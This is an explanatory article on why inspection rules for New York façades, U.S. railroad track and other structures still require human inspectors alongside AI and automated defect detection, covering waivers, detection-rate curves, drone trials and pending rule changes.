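# Why Safety Rules Still Require Human Inspectors Alongside Automated Detection

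## What inspection rules ask of people and what machines can do

A safety inspection is a planned search for defects, such as cracks, corrosion or worn track, before they cause an accident. For a long time, trained people did the searching with their eyes and hands. Cameras, lasers, ultrasonic probes and drones now collect much of the same evidence, and software picks out likely defects without a person searching for them. This is automated detection, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

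Many safety rules still require a person somewhere in the process, though how much they require varies by industry. Building façades in New York City, railroad track and steel highway bridges in the United States, airliner exteriors and nuclear plant components all come under different rules, while wind turbine blades have no dedicated rule for AI inspection. People who defend the human role usually cite accuracy, because a person may catch what a machine misses, and accountability, because somebody has to answer for the result. These two reasons often appear together, but they call for different work from the person.

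### Three jobs for a person

Keeping people involved is usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In inspection, this broad term covers three separate jobs.

Inspection rules give people three jobs. The first is to examine the object. In a hands-on inspection, the person is close enough to touch it, and often taps it, measures it or opens it up. In a visual inspection, the person only looks, directly or through binoculars or images. The second job belongs to the human verifier, who confirms or rejects what automated detection reports, either at a desk or through field verification, which means going to the object to confirm and measure the defect. The third belongs to the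 responsible inspector, the qualified person who signs the result and can face a penalty if it is wrong.

American railroad law contains all three. The federal Track Safety Standards, Part 213 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require a designated person to inspect the track on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for them to see it (section 213.233). On certain main lines with concrete crossties, railroads must also run a machine that measures wear beneath the rail, and within 48 hours a qualified person must visit every spot it identifies (section 213.234). The person who makes a visual inspection must sign or otherwise certify the record the same day (section 213.241).

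A rule can require any of these jobs without the others. Nobody can see inside a steel rail, so machines search for internal flaws. When a railroad tests its rails continuously from a moving vehicle, a suspect location does not legally count as a defect until a qualified person has verified it in the field. The record of that test need not include a signature. In an ordinary visual inspection, a person examines and signs, and there may be no machine output to check. A rule could also require only a signature, making a licensed engineer responsible for a drone survey.

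The errors a person can correct depend on the job the rule requires. A verifier who sees only the machine's reports can reject the wrong ones but can't find a defect the machine missed, whereas a person who examines the whole object can. Requiring a signature doesn't itself detect defects, though the liability attached to it may make the signer more careful. Having a verifier also doesn't guarantee a real check. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking.

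### Four ways to fix the human part

Rules for human inspectors specify a method, a frequency, a qualification or a performance level, often in combination. A rule may specify a method such as touching the wall. The Track Safety Standards set a frequency, requiring visual inspection twice a week for Class 4 and 5 track, which carries faster trains. The required qualification may be an engineer's licence or something less demanding, such as the at least 160 hours of supervised experience that operators of rail-flaw detectors need. Railroads designate their own track inspectors, and the Federal Railroad Administration has no certification process for individuals, according to its *Track Frequently Asked Questions*.

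A performance level sets a required result and leaves the means open. It can apply to the object being inspected. Section 213.237, for example, limits breaks from certain internal rail flaws to 0.1 per mile of Class 4 and 5 track per year. An owner who misses this target two years in a row must test the worst area more often or lower its track class, which slows the trains. A performance level can also apply to the inspection. NASA guidance describes tests of a method as used by a specific inspector. The tests must show with 95 percent confidence that the inspector finds more than 90 percent of flaws of a target size, and false reports must stay below a set limit. Pure performance rules are rare even here. Section 213.237, for example, also caps the interval between rail tests.

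This difference determines whether a better machine can replace a person. Suppose a laser-equipped car runs over a line every day and finds every place where the rails have spread too far apart, while inspectors on foot find half of them. Under section 213.233, the railroad must still send a person twice a week, because measuring devices may only "supplement" visual inspection. The car's better record doesn't change this, since the section sets no detection rate that would let a machine replace the inspector. A rule that requires a qualified inspector has the same effect, because software cannot hold the qualification.

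A railroad that wants to use the machine instead therefore needs a waiver, which is a regulator's permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. Under section 20103 of Title 49 of the United States Code, the Secretary of Transportation may waive a railroad safety rule if doing so is in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety, and must give public notice. The Association of American Railroads, a trade group, asked for a waiver in 2025. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), section 213.233 sets "the method and frequency" of visual inspection, so the railroads needed a waiver to change either. The railroads argued, as The Gazette reported, that safety improved in extended tests even when human inspections fell from twice a week to twice a month.

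In its December 2025 decision letter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the railroads' request, allowing participating railroads to cut visual inspections from two a week to one for five years. In return, they must run a track-measuring system at least monthly, have a qualified person review its data, and verify every defect in the field. The agency can modify or rescind the permission. If the system finds more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested, the railroad goes back to the normal inspection schedule. The waiver adds a performance threshold that the rule lacked, but the threshold is imperfect because it counts only the defects the machine records. A machine that missed defects would produce a lower defect rate and make the track look better than it is. The agency may run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results.

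### The steps of an automated inspection

An automated inspection begins with capture, the collection of images or measurements. Detection then marks possible defects, and classification names their type. A person or a machine judges how severe each defect is, decides what to do and, if necessary, arranges the repair. Developers have applied AI to every step before the repair itself.

At the capture stage, AI helps make the evidence usable. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (2026) describes a pilot on five power lines in which software checked the quality and viewing angle of workers' photographs and assessed the equipment in them. Drones produce far more images than anyone needs, and *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) describes recent drone models that run AI on board to filter and interpret images during flight. For the next stage,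 *BridgeEQA* (2025) surveys systems that detect and classify bridge damage, and *Edge-Optimized Vision-Language Models for Underground Infrastructure Assessment* (2026) presents a model that uses both images and text to describe the condition, location and severity of detected pipe defects. For the decision stage, *BridgeEQA* also lists systems that use large language models to draft maintenance plans from detected defects.

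An AI model that can detect a defect may still fail at later steps of an inspection. *HighwayVerse* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on images from highway inspections, with multiple-choice questions for each stage. A model got credit for the whole chain only if it noticed the defect, named it, answered at least one of three questions about its condition and chose the right maintenance. On drone images, one small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, judged correctly whether a defect was present 72 percent of the time but completed the whole chain in only 26 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that its answers at the first step were largely guesses. Compounding errors could also produce a similar drop, since a model that got each of four independent steps right 72 percent of the time would get all four right about 27 percent of the time. Stronger models may score higher, but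 errors will still accumulate across the steps, so a detection score alone is a poor guide to how well a system would do the inspector's whole job.

### How to read a detection curve

The power-line pilot reported 1,222 defect instances, a number that is hard to judge without knowing how many defects the system missed and how many of its reports were wrong. Engineers use two measures for this, and the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) gives standard definitions. Probability of detection is the share of existing defects of a given size that a method can be expected to find. A false call is a report of a defect where there is none.

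Probability of detection depends on size, so engineers draw it as a curve. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, trained a neural network to find cracks in photographs. They tested it on 239 images in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the true length of the crack, and recorded a hit or a miss for each. The curve they fitted is

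ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858 ln(a),

where *a* is the crack length in millimetres and *p* is the probability of detection. They compared it with two published curves for human visual inspection. One comes from a recommendation by DNV GL, a company that sets technical standards for ships and offshore structures, and rests partly on expert opinion. The other comes from a study by Campbell and colleagues, whose inspectors typically worked at arm's length from the steel. The three formulas give these percentages:

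| Crack length | AI on photographs | Human, DNV GL curve | Human, arm's-length study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 22% | 42% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | over 99% |

The network finds about half of all 10-millimetre cracks and about nine in ten at 100 millimetres. Its lead over the arm's-length inspectors disappears at around 150 millimetres. The study included no cracks longer than that, so the human curve beyond that point is an extrapolation. The result is still plausible, because a person rarely overlooks a very long crack, while software can mistake one for background.

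Engineers often reduce such a curve to the size at which the probability of detection reaches 90 percent. Here that is about 117 millimetres for the network, 139 for the arm's-length inspectors and 372 on the DNV GL curve. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains a stricter figure, a90/95, which is the flaw size for which one can be 95 percent confident that the probability of detection is 90 percent. A common way to demonstrate it is to find 29 flaws out of 29. A method that detects only 90 percent of flaws would do that less than 5 percent of the time, since 0.9 to the 29th power is about 0.047.

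A detection curve means little without the false-call rate. Software gives each possible crack a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the score above which it is reported. Kompanets and colleagues set that threshold very low, and the network missed 10 percent of the cracks and made false calls in 20 percent of the images. They accepted this because a missed crack can endanger the bridge, while a person can easily discard a false call. At the same rate, though, that person would have to clear false calls from 2,000 images in a survey of 10,000.

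The threshold also affects the comparison with people. Lowering it raises both detections and false calls, and *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that two methods are comparable only at equal false-call rates. Kompanets and colleagues compare only the detection curves. In their test, an inspector had already found and marked every crack, so the results cannot show how well the network would detect cracks that people miss, and the marks may have helped the software. The table is good evidence that software can find cracks in photographs of a bridge. It is much weaker evidence that a drone would find more cracks than an inspector on the same bridge, and the researchers recommend using both.

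Image quality matters as much as the software. According to the researchers' second formula, which includes resolution, the network finds a 50-millimetre crack 32 percent of the time at half a pixel per millimetre, 76 percent at three pixels and 95 percent at seventeen. They estimate that with one typical drone camera, the network beats visual inspection only at distances under about 3 metres.

### What the sensor can register

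Each curve applies to one type of defect and one kind of sensor. A crack that never reaches the surface does not show in a photograph, so software cannot find it there. The track-measuring systems in the railroad waiver record track geometry, such as the distance between the rails, their relative height and their alignment. The Federal Railroad Administration counts only geometry defects in the waiver's performance figures. A loose bolt or a cracked fitting can leave the geometry unchanged, and the system may then miss it even when its measurements are accurate.

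The share of track defects that machines can detect is disputed. The union that represents track maintenance workers says automated inspection can detect 26 percent of track-related defects and only a human can find the rest, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union has an interest in the answer because its members' work is at stake. Its figure also covers only which defects a machine can detect, not how well the machine finds them.

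Inspectors also miss defects. They cannot see a flaw inside a rail, and they may not notice a small change in the distance between two rails. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), David Fink, the head of the Federal Railroad Administration, praised the technology for "catching things that human eyes miss". A railroad that replaces a visual inspection with a machine run will catch some defects it would have missed, but it will miss others. Whether the track becomes safer depends on which of those defects derail trains and how soon the next visual inspection takes place.

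## Building façades in New York City

Owners of New York City buildings taller than six storeys must hire a professional to inspect the outside walls for anything that could fall on people below. The Façade Inspection and Safety Program covers about 17,000 of the city's roughly one million buildings, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *FISP Recommendations Report* (2025), which the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti wrote for the department. The responsible inspector is a licensed engineer or architect with at least seven years of experience in façade inspection, who files a report classing the building as safe, safe with a repair and maintenance programme, or unsafe. An unsafe building usually needs a sidewalk shed, a roofed structure that shields pedestrians, until the owner makes repairs. Inspectors can also face penalties, as one engineer did after a building partly collapsed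 in the Bronx in 2023.

An inspector looks over the entire façade, typically from the street with binoculars, and does a hands-on examination of vertical strips, called drops, from a hanging scaffold, a lift, ropes or a fire escape. Drones can now do much of the visual work better than a person with binoculars, but it is unclear how many drops they could replace. The federal railroad waiver reduced visual inspections in exchange for automated inspection runs, whereas New York has so far required more hands-on work as cameras have improved.

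### How touching the wall became a duty

In 1979, falling masonry killed a pedestrian in Manhattan. The city responded with Local Law 10 of 1980, which required owners to file a report on their street-facing walls every five years. *Local Law 102 of 2020*, the Buildings Department's 2021 report on drones by Hrubecky and Wan, traces the inspection methods that the city has required since then. The first rule named a scaffold or other platform as the preferred method but left the choice to the professional, who could comply without touching the wall by using magnified photographs or "remote observation equipment" instead.

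In December 1997 a large area of brick peeled off a building in Midtown. The wall stood more than 25 feet from the street, so the 1980 law did not cover it. A new law ended that exemption in 1998. The accompanying rule, in force from January 1999, required for the first time a physical examination of a "representative sample" of the wall. The professional decided what was representative, but had to include at least one path from the ground to the top of a street front.

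Since February 2020, the inspector has had to make a drop at least every 60 feet along each front that faces a public right-of-way, and open up cavity walls at those places in every second inspection cycle. The 2020 version of the rule was the first to mention drones. Under it, drones, high-resolution photography and similar methods do not "eliminate the requirements for close-up inspections".

The accidents of these years only partly support requiring more hands-on inspection. The bricks that fell in 1997 came off a wall that nobody was required to inspect. In May 2015 a piece of terra-cotta windowsill fell from an eighth floor and killed a child. City investigators found that the building's owners had filed their reports inconsistently, and found "some duplicity" involving the professionals they had hired. In December 2019 falling masonry killed the architect Erica Tishman near Times Square.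 The construction magazine ENR reported that the façade had already drawn a citation. Better detection does little when an owner hides defects or leaves known ones unrepaired. The requirement to open cavity walls has stronger support, because the department added it after several walls failed for lack of sound metal ties, a defect that may not be visible on the surface.

### What touch adds

*Changes to Façade Rule (FISP)*, a 2020 set of answers to inspectors' questions from the NYC Department of Buildings, explains that hands-on access allows sounding and the removal of loose material. The duty to open up cavity walls is a third reason to have a person on the scaffold.

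Sounding means tapping brick, stone or concrete, often with a rubber mallet, and listening. The tone changes if the steel supports behind the outer layer have corroded, even though a photograph of the same spot may show an intact surface. Inspectors cannot identify the exact problem from the change in tone, but it suggests where to open the wall.

Opening the wall is called probing, and it matters most for cavity walls, which have an outer layer of masonry, a gap and a backup wall. The outer layer depends on a grid of metal ties for sideways support. If the ties have rusted through, or if the builder left them out, the masonry can look sound until it comes away from the building. The inspector uses the probe to check that the ties are present, properly spaced and in good condition. The rule allows some exceptions, including for inspectors who can establish the ties' condition another way,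 so on this point it is already close to a performance rule.

Inspectors can make a façade safer while they examine it, because they can often remove a loose stone as soon as they reach it. A loose stone found by a drone stays in place until someone gets there.

Sounding, which means tapping a material and listening for hidden damage, clearly requires physical contact, but machines may become able to do it. Hrubecky and Wan describe a company whose drone carried a small acoustic sensor that landed on concrete dams in British Columbia and recorded how the material sounded. Software then looked for damage below the surface, and a qualified person checked the results. Façades are harder to test this way because they are much thinner than dams and combine many materials. Thornton Tomasetti's 2025 study for the city describes climbing and hanging robots with radar or ultrasonic probes, but treats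 them as early research that needs more proof before New York could use them.

The inspector's report must also analyse why each reported defect occurred, because a crack from rusting steel needs a different repair from a crack in worn mortar. Hrubecky and Wan argue that finding the cause requires a person to see the defect up close. That seems too strong as a general claim, since engineers diagnose some defects from good photographs, but it is more convincing where the cause lies behind the surface.

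### The department's test of machine learning

The Buildings Department's best-documented trial of AI took place at a public school in Brooklyn. The four-storey, C-shaped building measures about 250 feet by 150 and has brick walls capped with limestone copings. The School Construction Authority hired a software developer to evaluate the façade, and the department sent two teams of its own to compare results.

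A separate company photographed the school in summer 2020. The developer ran the photographs through a neural network trained on tens of thousands of labelled images. The network identified materials and marked cracks, stains, open joints and other damage. The department's Team A inspected the building under the ordinary façade rules in March 2021. Team B visited in May 2021 to compare the software's findings with the building.

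The software reported 8,597 separate defects, and Team B checked samples from each category. Hrubecky and Wan report one notable difference between the software and the human inspectors. Team A found a dislodged coping stone near a side entrance, which the software had labelled a crack rather than loose material and Team B had missed. The photographs showed the stone straight on and from above, which hid how far it had moved. Team A's photograph, taken from the ground, showed the displacement more clearly. Team A's inspector removed the broken piece.

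The department concluded that "the human element cannot be discounted", either in taking the photographs or in analysing the defects. The case of the loose stone supports a narrower conclusion. The software detected something at the right place but misclassified it, and the human team had the advantage of a better angle. Touch mattered later, when the inspector removed the piece, but there is no sign that anyone needed a mallet to tell that it was loose.

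Team B's failure to report the loose stone is weak evidence of how well people search. The team was checking only a sample of the software's findings, so it may never have reached the entry for that stone. If Team A removed the stone during its March visit, Team B could not have seen it hanging loose in May. Still, the miss shows a practical problem with having a person verify thousands of reports. Checking all 8,597 at one minute each would take 143 hours. A verifier who checks only a sample will leave some wrong labels uncorrected, and here one wrong label was on a stone that could have hurt someone.

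Several other differences make the comparison unreliable. The trees had different foliage on each visit, and almost a year passed between the photographs and Team B's inspection. In that time, defects could have worsened or been repaired, and the stone may have moved. The software developer had no control over the photographs and could not assemble them into its usual single corrected image of each wall. As a result, some photographs overlapped, which the developer estimated might have inflated the count by 10 to 15 percent. Nobody had asked the software's users to follow the façade rules, so they also recorded conditions that an inspector might leave out.

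The test therefore gives neither a probability of detection nor a false-call rate. Image-recognition software has also improved greatly since 2020, so the mislabelled stone is poor evidence of what a current system would do. The bridge study by Kompanets and colleagues is a better model for such a test, although steel bridges are a simpler subject than old masonry.

In a newer façade trial, from March 2024 to August 2025, several city agencies worked with T2D2, a company that sells AI inspection software, at the Jackie Robinson Recreation Center. The City of New York's *Automated Building Façade Inspections*, the project's public description, reports that the drone flights took less than two hours. The software marked possible efflorescence, the salt deposits that damp leaves on masonry, in pink and possible cracking in yellow. The flight time is useful evidence about speed, but judging accuracy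 would require comparing the marked images with a hands-on inspection of the same walls.

### A sample by hand, the whole wall by drone

Another case in the 2021 report supports using drones. An engineering firm told the department that it had seen nothing significant when it inspected a façade from the ground with binoculars, but then flew a drone and found cracks on top of 70 percent of the windowsills. Hrubecky and Wan relay this as the firm's account and do not say how many of the cracks were dangerous. The account is credible, though, because nobody on the street can see the top of an upper-floor sill. Sill defects can also be serious, since a falling sill caused the death in 2015.

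In that case, the drone had an advantage over binoculars. An inspector on a scaffold can also see the top of a sill and tap it, but only for sills within reach. The share of the wall within reach depends on the spacing of the scaffold drops. If a street front is 300 feet long and each platform lets the inspector reach a strip 20 feet wide, one drop every 60 feet means five drops, which cover 100 feet, or a third of the wall. At the 100-foot spacing that Thornton Tomasetti has proposed for some buildings, three drops would cover a fifth of the wall.

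If an inspector reaches a share *s* of the wall, and *n* defects lie scattered across it at random, the chance that at least one falls within reach is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For the 300-foot front this gives:

| | Drops every 60 feet | Drops every 100 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drops | 5 | 3 |
| Share of the wall within reach | 33% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching a single loose stone | 33% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching at least one of 3 | 70% | 49% |
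| Chance of reaching at least one of 10 | 98% | 89% |

Hands-on inspection is good for finding problems that affect the whole building but poor for finding one loose stone. If the builder left out wall ties or the steel is rusting everywhere, a few drops will probably reveal it, and the inspector can then order more. But two-thirds of isolated defects are out of the inspector's reach at the current 60-foot spacing, and four-fifths are at 100 feet. A narrower platform puts even more of them out of reach. Thornton Tomasetti defines a drop as access that allows at least 15 feet of hands-on inspection. If that means width, drops of the minimum size would cover a quarter of this wall at 60-foot spacing and 15 percent at 100-foot spacing.

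A drone can photograph the entire 300-foot front. Suppose an inspector finds 90 percent of the cracks within reach, while software finds only half of the cracks in the drone's photographs. The inspector's drops would then find 30 percent of all cracks on the front, and the drone survey would find 50 percent. The drops could also find up to 30 percent of the hollow areas behind undamaged surfaces, while an ordinary camera would find none. These rates are invented, but they show how a drone survey can detect defects less reliably than a person at any given spot and still find more of the visible defects on a building.

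Inspectors do not place their drops at random, because the rule requires them to examine the worst locations. A drone survey can help identify those locations and make the choice less arbitrary, but only where defects have some visible sign, such as a crack, a rust stain or a bulge. Of the city's 484 registered façade inspectors, 245 answered the department's survey, and 61 percent of those said drones could at least help in choosing where to make close-up inspections. The engineers whom Thornton Tomasetti interviewed also agreed that drones could not fully replace hands-on work. They earn their living from these inspections, but the physical reasons they gave, mainly the need for access to do sounding and other tests, hold regardless.

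In Singapore, drone images can satisfy the requirement for a visual inspection of the whole façade, but an inspector must still examine 10 percent of the surface by hand. More than 80 percent of inspections there use drones, according to the NYC Department of Buildings study. Since 2012, Chicago has made hands-on inspection optional for many buildings, with exceptions for late filers and for walls where a visual inspection raises concerns. Neither city can show whether its approach is safer than New York's, because cities often do not report façade accidents, Singapore had no earlier programme to compare with, and there is no comparison group of similar buildings left uninspected.

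### The 2025 proposals

New York had reasons other than drones to reconsider its rule. Sidewalk sheds are ugly and expensive, and some stay up for years. The share of filed reports that classed a building as unsafe rose from 6 percent in the inspection cycle that began in 2015 to 15 percent in the next, when the 60-foot spacing applied. The extra drops may have found more danger, but the increase also coincided with a provision that automatically reclassifies unrepaired defects from the previous cycle as unsafe, whether or not they are about to fall. The figures do not separate the two effects.

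The share of covered buildings whose owners filed nothing grew even faster, from 3 percent to 21 percent, though some of the missing reports arrived later. Thornton Tomasetti suggests that the cost of additional drops may have led some owners to accept penalties instead. If so, the stricter rule led to closer inspections of some buildings but also discouraged other owners from filing reports.

In November 2025, the firm recommended lengthening the basic inspection cycle from five years to six. It argued that published data show no significant decline in façade materials between the fifth and sixth year, and that inspectors today do far more than lawmakers expected in 1980. This is reasonable but hard to test, because New York's buildings have been on a five-year schedule since the programme began, so its filing records don't cover longer gaps.

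A second proposal would let some newer buildings go 12 years between hands-on inspections, with a visual inspection every three years. To qualify, a building would have to be less than 40 years old, have had at least one full inspection and be classed as safe. For buildings of ten storeys or more, the visual inspections would have to use drones with a view at least as good as that of a person six feet from the wall. If the images revealed a hazard, the building would lose its place in the scheme. About 9 percent of the buildings in the programme would be eligible.

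The records give the age limit some support. Inspectors classed 14 percent of buildings under 40 years old as unsafe, compared with 28 percent of older ones. But age is a rough guide. About half of new buildings needed repairs or were unsafe at their first inspection in the last cycle, which is why the requirement for a previous full inspection matters. The department could also reject an application because of the building's façade materials. This discretion matters because some materials fail with little visible warning, and photographs taken every three years would not help much with those.

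The proposal for 100-foot spacing excludes façades of terra cotta, natural or cast stone, concrete and stucco, as well as buildings with balconies. Terra cotta, for example, can shed pieces suddenly after repeated freezing, with almost no outward sign. The proposal's height limit is less convincing than these exclusions. It would allow buildings of up to 20 storeys, provided an inspector can readily observe them with binoculars from the street, but elsewhere in the same study Thornton Tomasetti calls binocular inspection "of little value" above ten storeys. A drone survey would be an obvious condition for the taller buildings in this group, since it would compensate for the coverage lost to wider spacing.

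Under the recommendations, façades with a record of chronic deterioration could also get an extra visual inspection halfway through the six-year cycle. Together, the proposals would replace a nearly uniform rule with one that requires hands-on inspection where hidden failure is likely and relies more on images elsewhere.

Thornton Tomasetti also recommended a pilot to compare drone surveys with hands-on inspections. The department would choose several buildings with different façade materials. One engineer would survey each entire exterior by drone, while another oversaw a traditional hands-on inspection. The department would then calculate the percentage of critical conditions found in the hands-on inspections that the drone surveys also detected, compare the costs, and evaluate computer-vision software on the drone images.

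This would be a much better test than the one at the Brooklyn school, but its main measure has a flaw. It treats the hands-on inspection as the full list of defects, so the drone can at best match it. If a drone found a row of cracked sills between two drops, the measure would not count them. The study is meant to show whether drones can exceed hands-on visual inspection, and that would require someone to go up and check the places where only the drone reported a defect. Those checks would also provide a false-call rate.

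The study's author has a commercial connection to the technology. ENR's *Machine Learning Takes a Crack at Facade Inspection* reports that engineers at Thornton Tomasetti spent two years developing T2D2 in the firm's research laboratory. T2D2 later supplied the software for the recreation centre trial. It may also have been the product in the Brooklyn test, though the evidence is not conclusive. Hrubecky and Wan do not name the developer, but they thank Badri Hiriyur of Thornton Tomasetti, who created T2D2, and the system won a Buildings Department competition in 2020. The software's origin also does not establish what stake, if any, the firm holds in T2D2 today.

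Thornton Tomasetti can also earn money from traditional inspections. Its *NYC Façade Inspection & Safety Program* describes the façade-compliance services it sells to building owners. The firm's former president, Raymond Daddazio, told ENR that "engineers are still going to stamp and seal a report", which describes a future in which AI changes the search but the responsible inspector stays. The firm's interests are a good reason for somebody else to run the pilot, and according to the study, the department, a university or a non-profit standards body would sponsor it. Those interests do not discredit the recommendations, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

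### What has changed by December 2026

Drones have become easier to use in New York. When Hrubecky and Wan wrote, a 1948 city law prevented drones from taking off or landing almost anywhere in the city. Since July 2023, operators have been able to fly them with a police permit. In a survey by the NYC Department of Buildings, 31 percent of the inspectors who responded had experience with drones. The department's *Buildings Bulletin 2021-012* (2021) also allows AI software that detects façade defects to supplement the inspector's work.

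Local Law 49 of 2025 removed the five-year inspection requirement from the city's administrative code, effective 1 October 2026, and provided for an interval of six to twelve years, the New York Real Estate Journal reported. The City Council passed the law before Thornton Tomasetti finished its study. The law lets the department lengthen the cycle but does not specify how much of each wall an inspector must touch.

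The changes to hands-on inspection still appear to be proposals. According to Thornton Tomasetti's *New York City Updates FISP, Reducing Sidewalk Sheds and Enhancing Façade Safety* (2025), the department expects to adopt its updates for the cycle beginning in 2030. In April 2026, Thornton Tomasetti's *NYC FISP Updates* (2026) still described them as proposed. The department has since placed a façade rule on its regulatory agenda for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The drone pilot does not appear to have begun.

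Until the department amends the 2020 rule, an owner who buys a drone survey must still pay for a drop every 60 feet, which limits the savings. For the 2021 report, the department asked several companies what they would charge to replace only the visual part of an inspection with drones. An engineering firm that files many façade reports quoted $218,500 for a 23-building housing estate, while the housing authority's consultants had quoted $141,450 without drones. For a second estate of 13 buildings, the firm quoted $141,500 and the consultants $161,500. Hrubecky and Wan concluded that there was probably no direct saving. Drone services have become cheaper since then.

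## Railroad track in the United States

On most main track in the United States, an inspector checks the rails twice a week, usually from a hi-rail, a road truck with extra wheels for running on track. The Track Safety Standards require only one inspection a week on slower lines with no passenger trains and less than 10 million gross tons of traffic a year. An inspector can check a neighbouring track from the same truck, so the standards also require the railroad to drive over or walk each main track at least once every two weeks.

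Railroads need a waiver only to send inspectors out less often, so the dispute is about what a second human inspection each week adds once machines check the track regularly. Much of the evidence both sides cite is not relevant to that question.

### What a geometry system measures

A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and other sensors on a moving rail vehicle to record the position of the two rails. Some systems ride in staffed cars. Freight railroads favour autonomous ones, which need no crew, and one supplier's compact version fits beneath a locomotive, as Progressive Railroading's *Hands-free machinery* (2026) shows. The system records five main quantities:

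- Gage is the distance between the rails, normally 56.5 inches.
- Profile is how evenly each rail runs up and down along its length.
- Alignment is how evenly each rail runs from side to side.
- Crosslevel is the height of one rail relative to the other at a single point.
- Warp is the change in crosslevel between two nearby points, a twist that can lift a wheel off the rail.

Software compares each measurement with the legal limit for that class of track, which doesn't require machine learning. On Class 4 track, where freight trains may run at 60 mph, the gage may reach 57.5 inches. Class 3 allows 57.75 inches at 40 mph, and Class 1 allows 58 inches at 10 mph. If the system measures 57.6 inches on Class 4 track, the track meets only the Class 3 limit, and trains must slow to 40 mph until a crew repairs it. A reading of 57.9 inches drops the track to Class 1. The Federal Railroad Administration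 calls a defect that lowers track by two or more classes a multiclass drop, and sets a much stricter limit on these defects.

In a 2023 letter that a federal appeals court later quoted, the agency said these systems "cannot directly detect" problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties, joint bars (the plates that bolt two rails together), switches and crossings. They can detect some of these problems indirectly. For example, a row of rotten crossties eventually lets the rails spread, which the systems then record as wide gage. But a cracked joint bar may hold the rails in place until it breaks.

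### Where AI vision comes in

Cameras can cover part of that list. BNSF, one of the largest American freight railroads, has a system called Track Health Optical Recognition (THOR), which photographs the track from several angles and uses trained models to find defects. According to BNSF figures reported by Murphy (2026) for the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, THOR photographed 165,000 miles in 2025 and found 1,900 defects, or a little over one per 100 miles. That rate is little evidence of THOR's accuracy without a count of the defects it missed.

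In January 2026 Matthew Keller, BNSF's general director of rail, told a conference that the company had deliberately not trained THOR to find load-bearing defects, which are regulated. These occur when a piece of metal jams between the rail and the plate beneath it, concentrating a train's weight on one spot. Keller said that BNSF has thousands of them, that each one found would force trains to slow to 25 mph, and that the company had no data linking them to broken rails. However, the Federal Railroad Administration's defect manual warns that they can cause sudden rail failure. BNSF's spokeswoman told Murphy that Keller was expressing personal views, and that THOR would need "significant further development" to detect these defects reliably.

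An AI system's findings therefore depend partly on what its owner wants to know. Human inspectors work for the same owner. A 2024 federal investigation found that BNSF's inspectors seemed reluctant to report conditions that required a speed restriction and often left load-bearing defects out of their reports. BNSF says it has since changed how it evaluates inspectors. These findings are a good reason for the regulator to inspect track independently, but a weak reason to prefer human inspectors to cameras.

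### Test programmes and lawsuits

According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the Long Island Rail Road has a waiver from the 1970s that lets it replace some visual inspections with geometry runs. The waiver allows one visual inspection a week, combined with a staffed geometry car run every quarter. In 2018 the agency approved programmes at the largest freight railroads to test different mixes of visual and automated inspection.

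BNSF ran its programme on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, in four phases. In the last phase, inspectors checked the main line only twice a month, while geometry cars ran at least twice a month. To stay in that phase, BNSF had to keep what the Federal Railroad Administration called "unprotected red tags" at or below 4.6 per 100 miles, a 34 percent reduction from the baseline. These were essentially geometry defects not already covered by a speed restriction.

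The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), sued to restore the normal inspections. It argued that the agency had not shown why the test required suspending them, or that the conditions would keep the track safe. The agency replied that it could not test a new combination of inspections while the old schedule continued. It also argued that most of the defects the union named alter the track geometry, and that inspectors would still find the rest in time. The D.C. Circuit found this reasoning adequate and rejected the challenge in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation* (2019).

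The agency's first point is only half right. Learning what happens to track when people inspect it less does require fewer human inspections, but to learn which defects each method finds, people and automated systems have to inspect the same track at about the same time.

In July 2020 BNSF asked to extend the arrangement across its network. Under its proposal, as described in a Federal Railroad Administration notice, a weekly risk calculation would determine whether each stretch of track received visual inspections twice a month, once a week or three times a week. In January 2021 the agency granted a five-year waiver for the original territory and for the 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. It refused to extend the waiver to the whole network, but set conditions under which BNSF could "expand implementation" later.

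BNSF applied in June 2021 to add another 4,717 miles, mostly on its Chicago to Seattle route. The agency refused in March 2022 because its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes railroads, unions and other interested groups, was still working on a national approach. The agency also refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern that year, and then ended the remaining test programmes. The committee's working group met 11 times and gave up in March 2024 without a consensus.

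BNSF challenged the Federal Railroad Administration's refusal to widen its waiver in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all", and gave it 100 days to try again. The agency responded that it preferred a national solution from the committee, that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and that BNSF's record so far did not justify one.

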